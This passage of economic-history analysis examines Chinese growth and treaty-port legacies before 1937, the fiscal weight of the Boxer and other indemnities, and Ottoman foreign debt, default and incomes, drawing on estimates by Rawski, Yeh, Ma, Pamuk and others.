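Together, these factories employed about 1.1 million people in a population of 500 million and produced a little over 2 per cent of national output in 1933. At that size, factory growth of 8 per cent a year adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the economy's annual growth. In Japan, factories produced about a quarter of output by 1936. *Measuring China's performance in the world economy* (Ye Ma, De Jong and Xu, 2022) finds that farming supplied more than 60 per cent of Chinese output in both 1912 and 1935. Food processing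 and textiles, much of it still in handicraft workshops, made up about 80 per cent of manufacturing.

### The argument over farm output

Whether the average Chinese person became better off before the war therefore depends mainly on the harvest. The American economist Thomas Rawski argued in a 1989 book that output per head grew by 1.1 or 1.2 per cent a year between the mid-1910s and the early 1930s, not far behind Japan. Yeh Kung-chia, who had helped construct the standard national accounts for 1933, put the rate at 0.33 per cent. Over 17 years, output per head would rise by about 21 per cent at Rawski's rate and about 6 per cent at Yeh's.

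The two men disagreed little about factories, railways or banks. No reliable national figures for farm output exist for the 1910s, so each had to find a substitute. Ma reports that Rawski's estimate would have fallen to 0.5 per cent if he had kept the older farm figures.

Yeh assumed that farm output grew by 0.8 per cent a year. The population estimates that go with his figure, 440 million people rising to 503 million, also imply growth of 0.8 per cent, so on his account farmers kept pace with population and no more. Rawski used several scattered series of farm wages. He reasoned that if hired labourers could buy more with their pay, each must have been producing more, and he arrived at growth in farm output of 1.4 to 1.7 per cent a year. (Ma describes this as growth per head, but his own calculations treat it as growth in total output, which is the only reading that fits Rawski's result.)

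Ma's calculations show how much this one assumption matters. They use Rawski's growth rates for every other sector.

| Farm output grows by | Farm output per head | National output per head | Output per head in Jiangsu and Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% a year (Yeh) | no change | +0.5% a year | +1.0% a year |
| 1.55% a year (middle of Rawski's range) | about +0.75% | +1.0% | +1.4% |

Wages are weak evidence for harvests. Most farmers worked their own or rented land, so hired hands were a minority, and their pay could rise even if output did not. For example, large numbers of people left northern China for Manchuria in these years, which could have raised wages in the villages they left. However, Yeh's assumption is no better documented, and the population figures behind it are rough.

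Marginal Revolution's *China and the Great Depression of the 1930s* (2015) cites a third estimate, the economic historian Ramon Myers's figure of about 0.33 per cent annual growth per head in the 1920s, as a reason to doubt that China was already growing explosively. This figure is identical to Yeh's and probably comes from him, so it adds little evidence. The safest conclusion is that output per head rose at a rate somewhere between very slow and moderate, and that the factories explain little of the increase.

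### Shanghai's hinterland and the rest of China

Ma tries to avoid the farming dispute by looking at the region where industry was concentrated. Shanghai alone made 41 per cent of China's manufactures in the 1930s. He estimates output in 13 sectors for the two provinces around it, Jiangsu and Zhejiang. For each sector, he calculates the region's share of gross national production and applies it to the sector's value added in the national accounts.

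In 1933 these provinces had 12 per cent of China's people, 15 per cent of its farm output and 57 per cent of its factory output. Their output per head was 55 per cent above the national average, but factories produced only 7 per cent of their total output. Brandt and colleagues suggest that modern industry may have reached 15 per cent in the region, but Ma's accounts come close to that share only if handicrafts are included.

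Most of the region's income lead also predated the treaty ports. Tax records from 1753 suggest that its income per head was already about 44 per cent above the average. Tax payments are a crude guide to income, but the treaty ports probably did not create the whole gap of 1933.

Growth after 1914 is better evidence of what the ports did. Using Yeh's cautious assumption about farming, Ma finds that output per head grew by 1 per cent a year in the two provinces and 0.53 per cent in China as a whole. Outside the two provinces and Manchuria, he puts growth at about 0.37 per cent. Rawski likewise thought other regions grew more slowly than average and that some may have become poorer.

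Nobody measured the region's output in the 1910s, though, so Ma projects it backwards from 1933, assuming that each sector grew as fast in Jiangsu as nationally. His estimate shows the region growing faster than China as a whole because it had more factories and banks and less farming. He calls the result a lower bound, since those factories and banks probably grew faster near Shanghai than elsewhere. But nearly a third of the gap in growth comes from his population figures, in which the region's population grows more slowly than China's. A small error in the estimates for the 1910s would change the result noticeably.

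Railway workers' height records offer a separate check. According to research by Stephen Morgan that Ma cites, men's average height rose by 0.7 centimetres a decade in the two provinces, compared with 0.25 in China as a whole.

Incomes had been diverging before 1914 too. Batson (2017), in *Mapping China's 19th century provincial incomes*, quotes a study in which Jiangsu became China's richest province between 1873 and 1918 while average provincial income fell by 0.2 per cent a year. A port could evidently grow for decades while the country stagnated.

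Some of Shanghai's growth spread to the surrounding region. Its investors financed mills in Nantong and Wuxi, and Wuxi became China's fifth-largest industrial city. Factories making cheaper goods moved to southern Jiangsu, and demand from the mills encouraged farmers to plant better cotton. These effects were strongest within a day or two's journey of Shanghai.

Ma attributes the boom to the legal and political protection that mill owners' property had in Shanghai's International Settlement, a district that British and American residents had formed in 1863. After the Qing dynasty fell in 1911, rival generals fought some 140 wars in under two decades, and many seized property to pay their troops. Inside the Settlement, a council of foreign businessmen ran the police and the roads. In 1911 it also took control of the Mixed Court, which heard cases against Chinese residents.

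That security surely mattered, but the First World War may also have helped. Shanghai's industry grew fastest between 1912 and 1925, and for part of that time the war kept European goods out of China, giving Chinese mills the kind of temporary protection that the treaties had ruled out. The Settlement that provided the security also gave its Chinese residents no seat on the council until 1928, though they made up 96 per cent of the population and paid the largest share of the taxes.

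### Rivals or teachers?

Many Chinese writers blamed foreign companies for keeping Chinese industry small. Foreign firms escaped many Chinese taxes, could often borrow at lower interest rates and were under the jurisdiction of their own consuls. In the 1970s, the American scholars Joseph Esherick and Frances Moulder argued more broadly that Western imperialism had hindered China's development.

The economist Hou Chi-ming had argued the opposite view in a 1965 book, that Chinese firms survived and grew beside foreign ones and used the techniques and markets foreigners had brought. Cotton spinning, the largest modern industry, is the best test of the two views. The historian Yan Zhongping's spindle counts, rounded here, show who owned the machines.

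| Owners | Spindles in 1913 | Spindles in 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 480,000 (59%) | 2,750,000 (54%) |
| Japanese | 110,000 (14%) | 2,140,000 (42%) |
| British and other Western | 230,000 (28%) | 220,000 (4%) |

Chinese owners had nearly six times as many spindles in 1936 as in 1913, so foreign mills did not drive them out. Total yarn output from China's factories rose from 221 million pounds in 1912 to 990 million in 1933, or from a third of India's output to almost four-fifths. Chinese weaving mills and hand-weavers wove much of this yarn into cloth that replaced imports, whose share of the cloth market fell from over 25 per cent in about 1910 to 8 per cent in the mid-1930s.

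The stable Chinese share is weaker evidence for Hou than it looks, because it fits two accounts equally well. Foreigners may have taken half of a market that Chinese owners would otherwise have supplied, or Chinese owners may have built mills only because foreigners showed them how. The Japanese advance also hurt particular Chinese firms. In Tianjin, Japanese companies bought several struggling Chinese mills in 1936.

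Evidence on how the mills worked supports Hou better. Chinese spinners began with coarse, cheap yarn and left the finer grades to foreigners. In the 1920s they bought Japanese machinery, replaced independent labour bosses with trained managers and moved into finer yarn. Brandt and colleagues report that between 1924 and 1936 Chinese spinning mills kept up with rising productivity in the Japanese mills in China and did better than the British ones. In weaving, incomplete records show Chinese output per loom rising from 59 to 84 per cent of the leading Japanese firms' level.

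Chinese owners clearly learned from foreigners, but they may not have needed foreign-owned factories in China to do so. They also hired foreign-trained engineers, bought machines abroad and sent their sons to study overseas, none of which required the treaty of 1895. Japan's spinning industry had grown with British machines and mostly Japanese owners.

Brandt and colleagues reject the argument that imperialism kept Chinese industry small, because Japan industrialized faster under similar treaties. Japan's experience does show that a country could industrialize despite a low tariff and foreign courts. But the two countries' circumstances had diverged by the time Chinese industry took off. Japan ended foreign jurisdiction in 1899 and regained full control of its tariff in 1911, and it had received a large indemnity from China after the war of 1894–95. Its government also built railways, schools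 and a central bank while the Qing court was still obstructing private factories. That difference in policy probably explains more of the gap in industrialization before 1895 than the treaties do.

### After 1937

Full-scale war with Japan ended the boom. In Shanghai's flour mills, the share of capacity in use fell by nearly 90 per cent between 1936 and 1945, and the fall in textiles was even steeper. Japanese forces occupied the International Settlement in 1941. After the Communist victory in 1949, many of Shanghai's industrialists moved to Hong Kong, where their money and skills gave the colony a 10-to-15-year head start over many other Asian economies.

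Industry survived, but much of it was now outside the south-east coast. Wartime governments had built plants in the interior and in Manchuria, and by 1952 China's industrial output was 65 per cent above its 1936 level, while the south-east coast's share had fallen from 66 to 37 per cent. Communist planners continued the shift, moving whole factories and their workers inland from Shanghai, and the coast's share reached a low of about 30 per cent in 1978.

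China's share of world trade also shrank after 1936. *Reading "China's Great Boom as a Historical Process"* (Batson 2021) quotes figures that put the share at 1.3 per cent in 1913 and 3.7 per cent in 1936. It was below 1 per cent from 1968 to 1980 and did not return to its 1936 level until after 2000.

Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shanghai nevertheless stayed richer than the rest of China. Their output per head was 58 per cent above the national average in 1952 and 61 per cent above in 1978. After China reopened to foreign trade and investment, the lead grew to 106 per cent by 2005. The region still had its skilled workers and coastal location, and both became more valuable when trade resumed.

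### Looking for the treaty ports in today's economy

Three studies try to trace such long-run effects to the treaty system. In *The Legacies of Forced Freedom* (2014), the economist Ruixue Jia follows treaty ports from the mid-eighteenth century to the present. She compares them only with other prefectures on the coast or the Yangtze, so both groups had access to water transport. Population grew faster in a prefecture once it became a treaty port, and the former ports' economies again grew faster than those of the other prefectures after China reopened in the late 1970s.

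The second advantage may be partly due to modern policy. In 1980 the Chinese government made Xiamen and Shantou, both former treaty ports, two of its first four special economic zones, which offered foreign investors tax breaks and other privileges. In 1984 it extended similar terms to 14 coastal cities, including Shanghai, Tianjin, Ningbo, Fuzhou and Guangzhou. If officials chose these cities for their harbours and existing trade, the former treaty ports would have done well in the 1980s even if foreign consuls had never lived there.

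Gan Jin studies the customs service rather than the ports. Native Customs stations taxed goods on traditional Chinese vessels. In 1902 the foreign-managed Chinese Maritime Customs Service took over those within 50 li (about 25 kilometres) of its own stations, while those further away stayed under Chinese officials. The new managers published the tax rules, kept proper accounts and dismissed corrupt staff. At Santuao, yearly revenue rose from 11,000 taels to 80,000 by 1906.

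In *Circle of fortune*, Jin (2023) compares 116 counties that bordered a Maritime Customs station but had no treaty port of their own. The Maritime Customs took over Native Customs stations in 16 of them. Satellite images from 2000 to 2010 show that these 16 counties were about 48 per cent brighter at night than the others, after adjustment for location and earlier population. Economists use night-time light as a rough measure of economic activity.

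The service may have picked promising places, so Jin also uses the 25-kilometre rule to predict takeovers from the share of each county inside the circle. This raises the estimate a great deal, to 1.129 on a logarithmic scale, making the affected counties about three times as bright. Such a large effect from a change in customs management a century earlier is hard to believe.

Land within 25 kilometres of a treaty port is now often on the edge of a large city, so it would be brightly lit regardless of who had run the customs. Jin tests this explanation with 82 counties around other Maritime Customs stations that took over nothing, and finds no significant effect of lying inside the circle. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2.2 to +1.25. This includes the effect of 1.15 that Jin finds for the same measure in the main sample, so the test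 cannot rule out that being near a large city explains the main result.

The comparison group is also a problem, because records do not show which of the other 100 counties had Native Customs stations under Chinese control and which had none. Some of the 48 per cent may therefore reflect the trade that had brought a customs station to a county.

Jin attributes the lasting effect to norms of honesty, and finds that firms in the affected counties reported less corruption in a survey from the early 2000s. If this explanation is right, the benefit came from clear rules and honest staff. Foreign managers introduced these in 1902, but a Chinese government could have done the same.

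*The Legal Origins of Financial Development* (Levine, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares Shanghai's neighbouring British and French concessions between 1845 and 1936 to test whether British law was better for banking and finance than French law. The Mixed Courts, formed in 1869, gave Western law more force in both concessions, and a 1926 agreement returned the courts to Chinese control. The British concession's financial lead widened after the courts were formed and shrank after the 1926 agreement.

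The comparison is unusually close because the districts lay side by side and shared the same harbour, hinterland and wars. The second change is harder to interpret than the first, since strikes and boycotts aimed mainly at the British had spread through Shanghai in 1925. Banks could also move a few streets from one district to the other, so the British district could gain at the French district's expense without any increase in lending in Shanghai or China as a whole.

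The same problem affects comparisons between cities. Suppose the Yangtze delta had room for one great commercial city, with an income of 150 per head, while the second city had 100. If the treaties made Shanghai the great city instead of Suzhou, its older rival, comparing the two today would attribute a 50 per cent gain to the treaties. Yet the delta as a whole would have been just as rich if Suzhou had become the great city and Shanghai the second.

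Shanghai's growth probably did not all come at Suzhou's expense, since the Settlement protected investors during the civil wars and brought in foreign capital. But the height of Shanghai's skyline does not measure how much of that growth was new, or what the rest of the country paid. For example, the foreign powers demanded the customs takeover of 1902 to secure payment of the Boxer indemnity. Honest customs officers may have enriched 16 counties, but they were also collecting money for foreign governments from taxpayers all over China.

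## How heavy were the indemnities and foreign-controlled debts?

The Boxer indemnity, which the customs takeover of 1902 helped to secure, was the largest of four that China accepted after losing wars. It followed the uprising of 1900. The Boxers, an anti-foreign movement, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with the Qing court's support, and troops from eight countries then captured the city.

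| Settlement | Sum | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1842, to Britain | 21 million dollars (about 15 million taels) | Instalments until the end of 1845; 5% interest if late |
| 1860, to Britain and France | 16 million taels | Mostly from two-fifths of customs revenue |
| 1895, to Japan | 230 million taels | Up to seven years; no interest if China paid within three |
| 1901, to eleven powers | 450 million taels | 39 years at 4% interest |

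China paid off the first two indemnities within a few years. The 1842 indemnity included 12 million dollars for the war, 6 million for the opium and 3 million for debts that Cohong merchants owed to British traders. British troops stayed on two islands off the coast until China had paid.

The indemnity of 1895 was far larger. *The impact of the first Sino-Japanese war indemnity* (Dong and Guo, 2018) puts it at about a quarter of Japan's yearly GDP, and it was more than two years' revenue for the Qing central government. To avoid interest on the indemnity, China borrowed about £48 million in Europe and finished paying Japan in 1898. The first of the three loans carried only 4 per cent interest because the Russian government guaranteed it. The last, in 1898, carried 4.5 per cent, but China received only £83 for every £100 it had to repay, which made the effective rate about 5.8 per cent a year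 over the loan's 45-year term.

An indemnity can also cost more than its face value. The paying country has to export more or import less to obtain foreign currency. If the extra exports push down export prices, its terms of trade worsen, so each export buys fewer imports. Economists call this the transfer problem. Dong and Guo find that China's terms of trade improved after the war, unlike those of France after it lost to Prussia in 1871. Borrowing in Europe probably helped, because it spread China's own payments over decades.

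### 450 million taels at 4 per cent

If China had repaid the Boxer indemnity of 450 million taels in equal yearly sums over 39 years at 4 percent interest, each payment would have been about 23 million taels (450 × 0.04 ÷ (1 − 1.04⁻³⁹)). That is roughly 0.06 tael per person for a population of 400 million.

Deng (2021), in *Ultra-low Tax Regime in Imperial China, 1368-1911*, puts the main tax on land and people at about 0.08 tael a head, and the slack-season wage of an unskilled labourer in Beijing in the 1850s at 0.05 to 0.08 tael a day. At that wage, the indemnity cost about a day's pay per person each year, or five days' pay for a family of five with one earner.

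The actual schedule started lower and rose in steps.

| Years | Yearly payment (million taels) |
|---|---|
| 1902–10 | 18.8 |
| 1911–14 | 19.9 |
| 1915 | 23.3 |
| 1916–31 | 24.5 |
| 1932–40 | 35.4 |

These payments add up to 982 million taels, compared with 896 million under the level plan, because China repaid the principal more slowly and owed interest on it for longer. In 1902 the interest alone was 18 million taels, so the first payment reduced the debt by less than a million. After paying 169 million taels over nine years, China would still have owed about 441 million.

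The last increase in indemnity payments came when the loans of 1895 and 1896 were due to end, which kept the total burden fairly even. Chang and Kao (2023), in *Modern China's financial obligations and strategies, 1901–1925*, write that the plan attached to the settlement set payments of about 42 million taels a year. That is too high for the indemnity alone but matches the combined cost they give for the indemnity and the earlier foreign loans, 1.65 billion taels over 39 years.

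### Small compared with income, large compared with revenue

Albert Feuerwerker estimated China's national income in the 1880s at about 3,340 million taels a year. H. B. Morse, an American who had worked for the customs service, later put all Chinese taxes at 284 million taels, of which 99 million were for the central government. The table compares both estimates with the yearly payments.

| | Indemnity alone, level plan (23 million) | Indemnity and earlier loans (42 million) |
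|---|---|---|
| Share of national income | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Share of all taxes | 8% | 15% |
| Share of central revenue | 23% | 42% |

Historians describe the same indemnity so differently because they compare it with different revenue figures. MIT Visualizing Cultures puts the 450 million taels at one and a half times the dynasty's annual tax revenue, which is about right if all taxes are counted. The indemnity was four and a half times the central government's annual revenue.

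France managed to pay a larger indemnity relative to its national income. After 1871 it paid Germany 5 billion francs, about a quarter of a year's national income, in under three years. The principal of the Boxer indemnity was only about 13 per cent of China's annual national income. But the French government could borrow from its own citizens and raise taxes to repay them, whereas the Qing central government collected only about 3 per cent of national income. If it had collected 10 per cent, the payments of 42 million taels a year would have taken an eighth of its revenue instead of more than two-fifths.

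Most of the remaining revenue was already committed. The court could not stop paying soldiers and officials without risking a mutiny, so a new fixed charge mainly reduced what it could spend on schools, railways or flood defences. Payments of about 1 per cent of national income can therefore leave a government almost unable to act.

China's low taxes were partly its own choice. Deng traces them to a Confucian ideal of light government, the fear of peasant revolts and a decision in 1712 to freeze the total land and poll tax at about 30 million taels. The government kept to this limit until 1850, even though farmland and population grew. But Deng's tax figures probably understate what people paid, because local collectors kept much of what they took. In the grain tax alone, they collected at least 10 million units of rice on top of the 4 million due to Beijing.

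### Paying a gold debt in silver

Article VI of the Boxer Protocol defined the indemnity as "a gold debt" (UCLA, *Boxer Protocol (Peking)*), but China collected its taxes in silver and copper. When the protocol was signed in September 1901, the customs tael was worth 3 British shillings. The following May, Arthur Balfour told the House of Commons that it had fallen to about 2 shillings and 3 pence (Hansard, 1902). This fall raised the cost of a £2.8 million payment by a third, from 18.8 million taels to about 25 million.

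China kept paying the silver amounts listed in the schedule until the end of 1904. The foreign powers, led by the United States, then demanded the difference. According to Chang and Kao, China agreed to pay 8 million taels for the past and to follow the price of gold in future, and it borrowed the money from HSBC, a British bank in Hong Kong. They think China had legal grounds to refuse, since the schedule set the payments in taels, but the empress dowager Cixi had decided to keep the powers friendly.

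The link to gold could also help China. Silver rose so steeply during the First World War that the tael was worth more than 6 shillings by 1919, which made the older gold loans much cheaper to repay.

### How the provinces found the money

China pledged the salt tax, the native customs near the treaty ports and whatever maritime customs revenue remained after payments on earlier loans. Those payments already took most of that revenue, so the court required the provinces to pay shares of nearly the whole first payment of 18.8 million taels. Jiangsu owed 2.5 million taels a year, Sichuan 2.2 million and poor, mountainous Guizhou 200,000.

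To secure the loan of 1898, the government had already pledged likin receipts from parts of five provinces in and around the Yangtze valley. It placed these receipts under the customs service and promised to compensate the provinces from other taxes. Ho (2001), in *Reflections on the Late Qing Centre-Province Fiscal Relations*, finds that the replacement money fell short and that governors appealed repeatedly without success. The arrangement suited the central treasury, which had little reason to fix it.

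Ho explains that ideology and practical difficulties still kept the government from taxing land more fully, so the provinces raised the price of salt, taxed home-grown opium, introduced many small taxes and minted coins with less metal than their face value required. The salt surcharge took a larger share of income from the poor, because they ate about as much salt as the rich. The copper coins lost value as the mints produced more, so workers paid in copper lost purchasing power.

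The frontier provinces of Guangxi, Gansu, Xinjiang, Yunnan and Guizhou also suffered, because they had relied on subsidies from richer provinces, which now had to send their spare revenue to Beijing. Comparing payments with the average Chinese income misses these losses, since a border garrison could lose its funding even if its own province owed little.

Historians disagree about how this affected the central government. *Public Finance* (2022), a chapter in the Cambridge Economic History of China, describes a court that gradually lost control of the provinces as it tried to pay its foreign debts and carry out expensive reforms at the same time. Liu dates the loosening of control to earlier wars, when the central government had told the provinces to find their own money. Ho thinks the quotas strengthened Beijing in the short term. They brought in substantial revenue, partly because the governors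 knew the foreign powers supported the demands. Provinces that held money back did so because they were weak.

These views are compatible if the court could still extract money in 1905 but lost support by doing so. Sichuan's contributions to the central government had grown substantially, and in 1911 protests there against a foreign loan and the nationalization of a local railway helped to start the revolution that ended the dynasty. The indemnity alone does not explain the revolution, because the reforms also cost money and the railway dispute had local causes.

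After the revolution, foreign control of revenue became more direct. Chinese officials had previously held the customs revenue, but now the foreign head of the customs service banked it and paid creditors before releasing the rest. In 1913 the new republic borrowed £25 million from foreign banks and accepted foreign managers for its salt tax.

The salt tax yielded 69 million Chinese dollars after costs in 1915. About 24 million went towards the Boxer indemnity and 12 million towards interest on loans, while the government received 28 million. Morse estimated that the Qing central government had received only 13 million taels from salt, or about 20 million dollars. The republic therefore had more salt revenue to spend than the Qing government had, even after foreign creditors had taken about half.

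### What China did not pay

The foreign powers never collected the full 982 million taels. In 1908 the United States decided that its claim had been too high and returned about $11 million plus interest, which paid for Chinese students in America and a school that became Tsinghua University. When China entered the First World War in 1917, the Allies let it defer most payments for five years, and it stopped paying Germany and Austria-Hungary, whose shares made up about a fifth of the total. The Soviet government gave up Russia's share, the largest, in 1924. Britain and others later spent much of their shares on education and railways in China. Payments stopped during the war with Japan, after China had paid about two-thirds of the scheduled total.

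Another dispute over currency began when the five-year pause ended. By December 1922 the French paper franc had lost more than half its value in gold, and China hoped to pay several countries in paper francs, but they insisted on gold. France refused to ratify a treaty that would let China raise its customs duties, and it considered having the foreign banks withhold the customs revenue. China accepted the demand for gold in 1925.

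Chang and Kao argue that China's decision to honour its debts kept the peace with the Western powers and eventually helped it regain tariff autonomy. The link is hard to prove, because the powers had other reasons to give up control of the tariff, including Chinese boycotts and the Nationalist victory in the civil war of the 1920s. China also had little choice about paying once a foreign official controlled the customs revenue.

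The Chinese government often failed to pay debts backed only by its promise, though creditors who controlled a Chinese tax could expect payment. In 1922 the finance minister, Luo Wengan, tried to settle a group of overdue loans from Austrian lenders, some of whom had become Italians when Italy annexed Trieste. He agreed to replace the loans with a new one of £5.8 million. His political enemies accused him of taking a bribe and had him arrested. The courts cleared him after more than seven months, but Chang and Kao write that later ministers did not dare to deal with such debts.

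### Ottoman borrowing and default

The Ottoman government took on most of its foreign debt voluntarily, though often to pay for wars it could hardly avoid. It borrowed £3 million in 1854 to fight Russia in the Crimean War. The bonds paid 6 per cent and sold for £80 per £100 of face value, so buyers earned 7.5 per cent. A year later its allies, Britain and France, guaranteed a further loan of £5 million. The Ottoman economy had hardly changed, but because investors trusted the guarantors, they bought 4 per cent bonds at slightly more than face value.

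Without such a guarantee, later loans became much more expensive. By 1874 the government was selling 5 per cent bonds at less than half their face value, for a yield of over 11 per cent. Over twenty years it had issued bonds with a face value of about 239 million liras and received about 127 million, so interest of 5 per cent on the face value amounted to more than 9 per cent of the money received. Yearly payments on the debt had risen to 12 to 14 million liras, more than half of the state's revenue and perhaps 6 or 7 per cent of GDP.

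The government could keep this up only by borrowing more. Pamuk, in *Economic Growth in Southeastern Europe and Eastern Mediterranean, 1820-1914*, describes how a financial crisis that spread through Europe in 1873 coincided with a severe famine in central Anatolia in 1873–74. In October 1875 the government announced that it would pay only half the interest in cash, and in 1876 it stopped paying altogether.

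After losing the war of 1877–78 with Russia, the Ottoman Empire also accepted an indemnity, of about 35 million liras. A later agreement set the payments at 350,000 liras a year without interest, so they would take a century. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, the payments were worth only about 7 million liras when they began. The real burden was therefore far smaller than that of China's indemnities, which carried interest or had to be paid quickly.

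### Taxes in the creditors' hands

In December 1881 the Ottoman government and its bondholders agreed to cut the debt by almost half. In return, the government gave the new Ottoman Public Debt Administration its revenue from salt, tobacco, alcoholic drinks, stamps and fishing, along with the silk tax in some districts. The bondholders' representatives ran the administration, which by the eve of the First World War employed more people than the finance ministry. In 1883 the administration passed the tobacco monopoly to a foreign-owned company, the Régie, for a fixed rent of 750,000 liras a year. The Régie's armed guards fought a long and deadly campaign against smugglers, many of whom were tobacco growers avoiding the low prices it paid.

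The taxes ceded to the Ottoman Public Debt Administration in 1881 brought in about 2 million liras a year at first and over 4 million by 1911. Estimates of the administration's share of all government revenue are much higher, up to about a third, when they include taxes it later collected for other loans and for railways. In June 1914, half of expected revenue was due to go to the administration, but this figure probably includes everything owed through it at a time of crisis.

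At first the ceded taxes were about 1.3 per cent of Ottoman GDP, close to the share that China paid on the Boxer indemnity and its earlier loans. But according to Pamuk's figures, the Ottoman government collected a far larger share of its economy in tax than the Qing central government did. His totals for the last two periods exclude revenue under the Public Debt Administration.

| | 1840–42 | 1880–82 | 1913–14 |
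|---|---|---|---|
| Central tax revenue (million liras) | 5.6 | 16 | 31 |
| Tax per head (in liras of 1913) | 0.38 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| Central tax revenue as a share of GDP | 4.3% | 10.0% | 11.7% |

Tax per head more than tripled. Pamuk attributes most of the increase to better collection, since tax rates did not rise. The government took back part of what private tax collectors had kept, and its officials reached more farmers. The burden on taxpayers rose less than the government's receipts, because some of them had paid much the same before without the money reaching Istanbul.

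The GDP figures are rough, and an error of one lira in income per head would change the last percentage by about a point. Even so, the government raised a larger share of output on the eve of the First World War than before the default, although creditors controlled some of its most dependable taxes. This suggests that foreign creditors did not leave the state without fiscal power. Adding the roughly 4 to 5 million liras under the administration would raise the last percentage to about 13.5 per cent.

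The government's share of output rose by 5.7 percentage points in the forty years before 1880, but by only 1.7 in the thirty-odd years after. Foreign control may explain part of the slowdown, but so may the fact that the government had already made the easiest gains.

### Did foreign control make borrowing cheaper?

The empire could borrow again after 1881, and by the early twentieth century it was paying about 5 per cent interest, less than half the rate of 1874. Birdal attributes much of this improvement to the Public Debt Administration, which investors trusted because their own representatives ran it. In a 2015 book on foreign financial control in the Middle East and the Balkans, Ali Coşkun Tunçer found that such control did most to restore a country's credit where it covered substantial revenue and the government cooperated.

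Part of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because interest rates were falling across Europe and any borrower that had just cut its debt almost in half would have been less likely to default. Pledging a tax to one loan also makes that loan safer by leaving less revenue for other creditors, so a low rate on a secured loan does not prove that the state as a whole was more creditworthy. Still, the contrast between the loans of 1854 and 1855 suggests that outside guarantees mattered a great deal to lenders, and the administration provided something similar.

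Tunçer also sees a drawback. A government that can borrow cheaply against taxes run by foreigners has less need to build an honest tax service of its own or to bargain with its taxpayers for more money. The settlement of 1881 made this worse because any extra yield from the ceded taxes went to the bondholders, so Ottoman officials gained nothing for the treasury by catching salt smugglers. A new agreement in 1903 gave the government three-quarters of the yield above a fixed amount, and both sides then had a reason to improve collection.

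The administration also did some useful work that the government had neglected. It found new markets for salt in India and supported a school in Bursa that taught silk growers how to avoid diseased eggs, and silk production recovered. It aimed to raise more tax for bondholders, but the growers gained too. It made such improvements only for goods whose taxes it controlled, and a bondholders' council had no reason to pay for primary schools or roads in places that produced little revenue.

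### Railway guarantees

Creditors' control of taxes also helped to finance railways. Investors doubted that a line across the Anatolian plateau would earn enough, so the government promised companies a minimum income for each kilometre. For the line from Izmit to Ankara, which a German-led company began in 1889, the guarantee was 15,000 francs per kilometre a year. If the railway earned 9,000 francs per kilometre, the government would owe the other 6,000. Over nearly 490 kilometres, it would owe about 2.9 million francs a year, or almost 130,000 liras.

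The money came from the tithe, a tax on crops, in districts along the route, and the Public Debt Administration collected it for the company. The guarantee made railways possible where the state could not have afforded to build them, and as farmers planted more grain for sale, the increase in tithe revenue repaid part of the cost. But the guarantee also weakened the company's incentive to attract traffic. As long as a line earned less than the minimum, an extra train added to the company's costs without increasing its total income, because the extra fare revenue reduced the government's payment.

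### War, palaces and interest

In one common account, the Ottoman government was to blame for its own debt. Between 1854 and 1875 it borrowed to fight wars, cover deficits, pay interest on earlier loans, buy one of Europe's largest fleets of armoured warships and build palaces on the Bosphorus. Some of the money went into railways in the Balkans, but most of the loans funded nothing that could earn the money to repay them. The effective cost of borrowing was more than 9 per cent, so even quite good investments would have lost money.

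Palace building explains little of the Ottoman debt. Dolmabahçe, the most famous palace, cost about 5 million liras, a small part of the 127 million that the treasury received. Military spending mattered much more, and some of it was forced on the empire, which fought Russia twice in 25 years. Losing provinces also meant losing taxpayers. Lenders share some of the blame, since banks earned commissions on each new issue and passed most of the risk to bond buyers.

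The opposing account stresses the decades after 1881, when creditors took money out of a poor country that badly needed investment. Pamuk's earlier work partly supports this, finding that for about twenty years after the settlement the empire paid its foreign lenders more than it received in new loans. Those payments came from taxes that could have built roads and schools. But the 1881 agreement had also cut the yearly cost of the debt from over 12 million liras to a small fraction of that. Much of any further saving would probably have gone to the army, since it was already the largest item in the budget.

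## Did incomes and wages rise or fall?

Between 1820 and 1913, output per head in what is now Turkey rose by about three-quarters, on the best available estimate. China's was about the same in 1912 as in 1840. Western Europe's roughly tripled between 1820 and 1913, so both countries became much poorer by comparison. These long-run figures don't show that workers' pay fell sharply in some decades, and some of the early ones are little better than informed guesses.

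### Output per head in Turkey

Pamuk estimates GDP per head for the area of modern Turkey in 1990 international dollars and compares it with the average for 12 western European countries.

| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 680 | 880 | 1,200 |
| Western Europe | 1,245 | 2,086 | 3,688 |
| Turkey as a share of western Europe | 55% | 42% | 33% |

Turkish output per head grew by 0.5 per cent a year before 1870 and 0.7 per cent afterwards, a rate at which it would take about a century to double.

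The 1913 figure is the firmest of the three. Pamuk starts from estimates for 1950 and works backwards, first to 1923 using national accounts, then across the First World War using a study of farm output, manufacturing and trade. According to that study, output per head fell by half or more during the war and did not recover until 1929. He checks the result against work by Vedat Eldem, who used Ottoman tax records, trade statistics and censuses to estimate income in the Turkish provinces at about £10 a head just before the war.

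Ottoman farm statistics begin only in 1897, so Pamuk cannot estimate income in 1820 and 1870 by adding up output. Instead, he works backward from the 1913 figure, choosing growth rates that seem to fit the evidence on taxes, trade and wages. Eldem had assumed that income grew as fast as tax receipts, but Pamuk rejects this because better tax collection explains much of the rise in receipts.

Pamuk tests his choice of growth rate by trying others for the Middle East as a whole, where he estimates that income per person grew by 0.56 per cent a year. Growth of 1 per cent would imply an income of only 405 dollars in 1820, barely above the 400 dollars that Angus Maddison, whose international figures Pamuk builds on, treated as the minimum for survival. With no growth, income in 1820 would have been 1,023 dollars, at least as high as in southern Europe. The true rate therefore probably lay between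 zero and 1 per cent.

The test is less strict for Turkey alone, which was richer than the regional average by 1913. Growth of 1 per cent a year would imply a Turkish income of about 475 dollars in 1820, which is very poor but possible. No growth would make Turkey almost as rich as western Europe in 1820, which is hard to believe. Turkish incomes very likely rose, but they may have risen by much less than three-quarters or more than doubled.

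The growth was also uneven. Pamuk estimates that output per head fell by 4 per cent over the 1870s, a decade of war, default and famine. By 1913 income was about £12 a head in Lebanon and £11 in Syria, but only £7 in Iraq, which traded through the Gulf and attracted less foreign investment.

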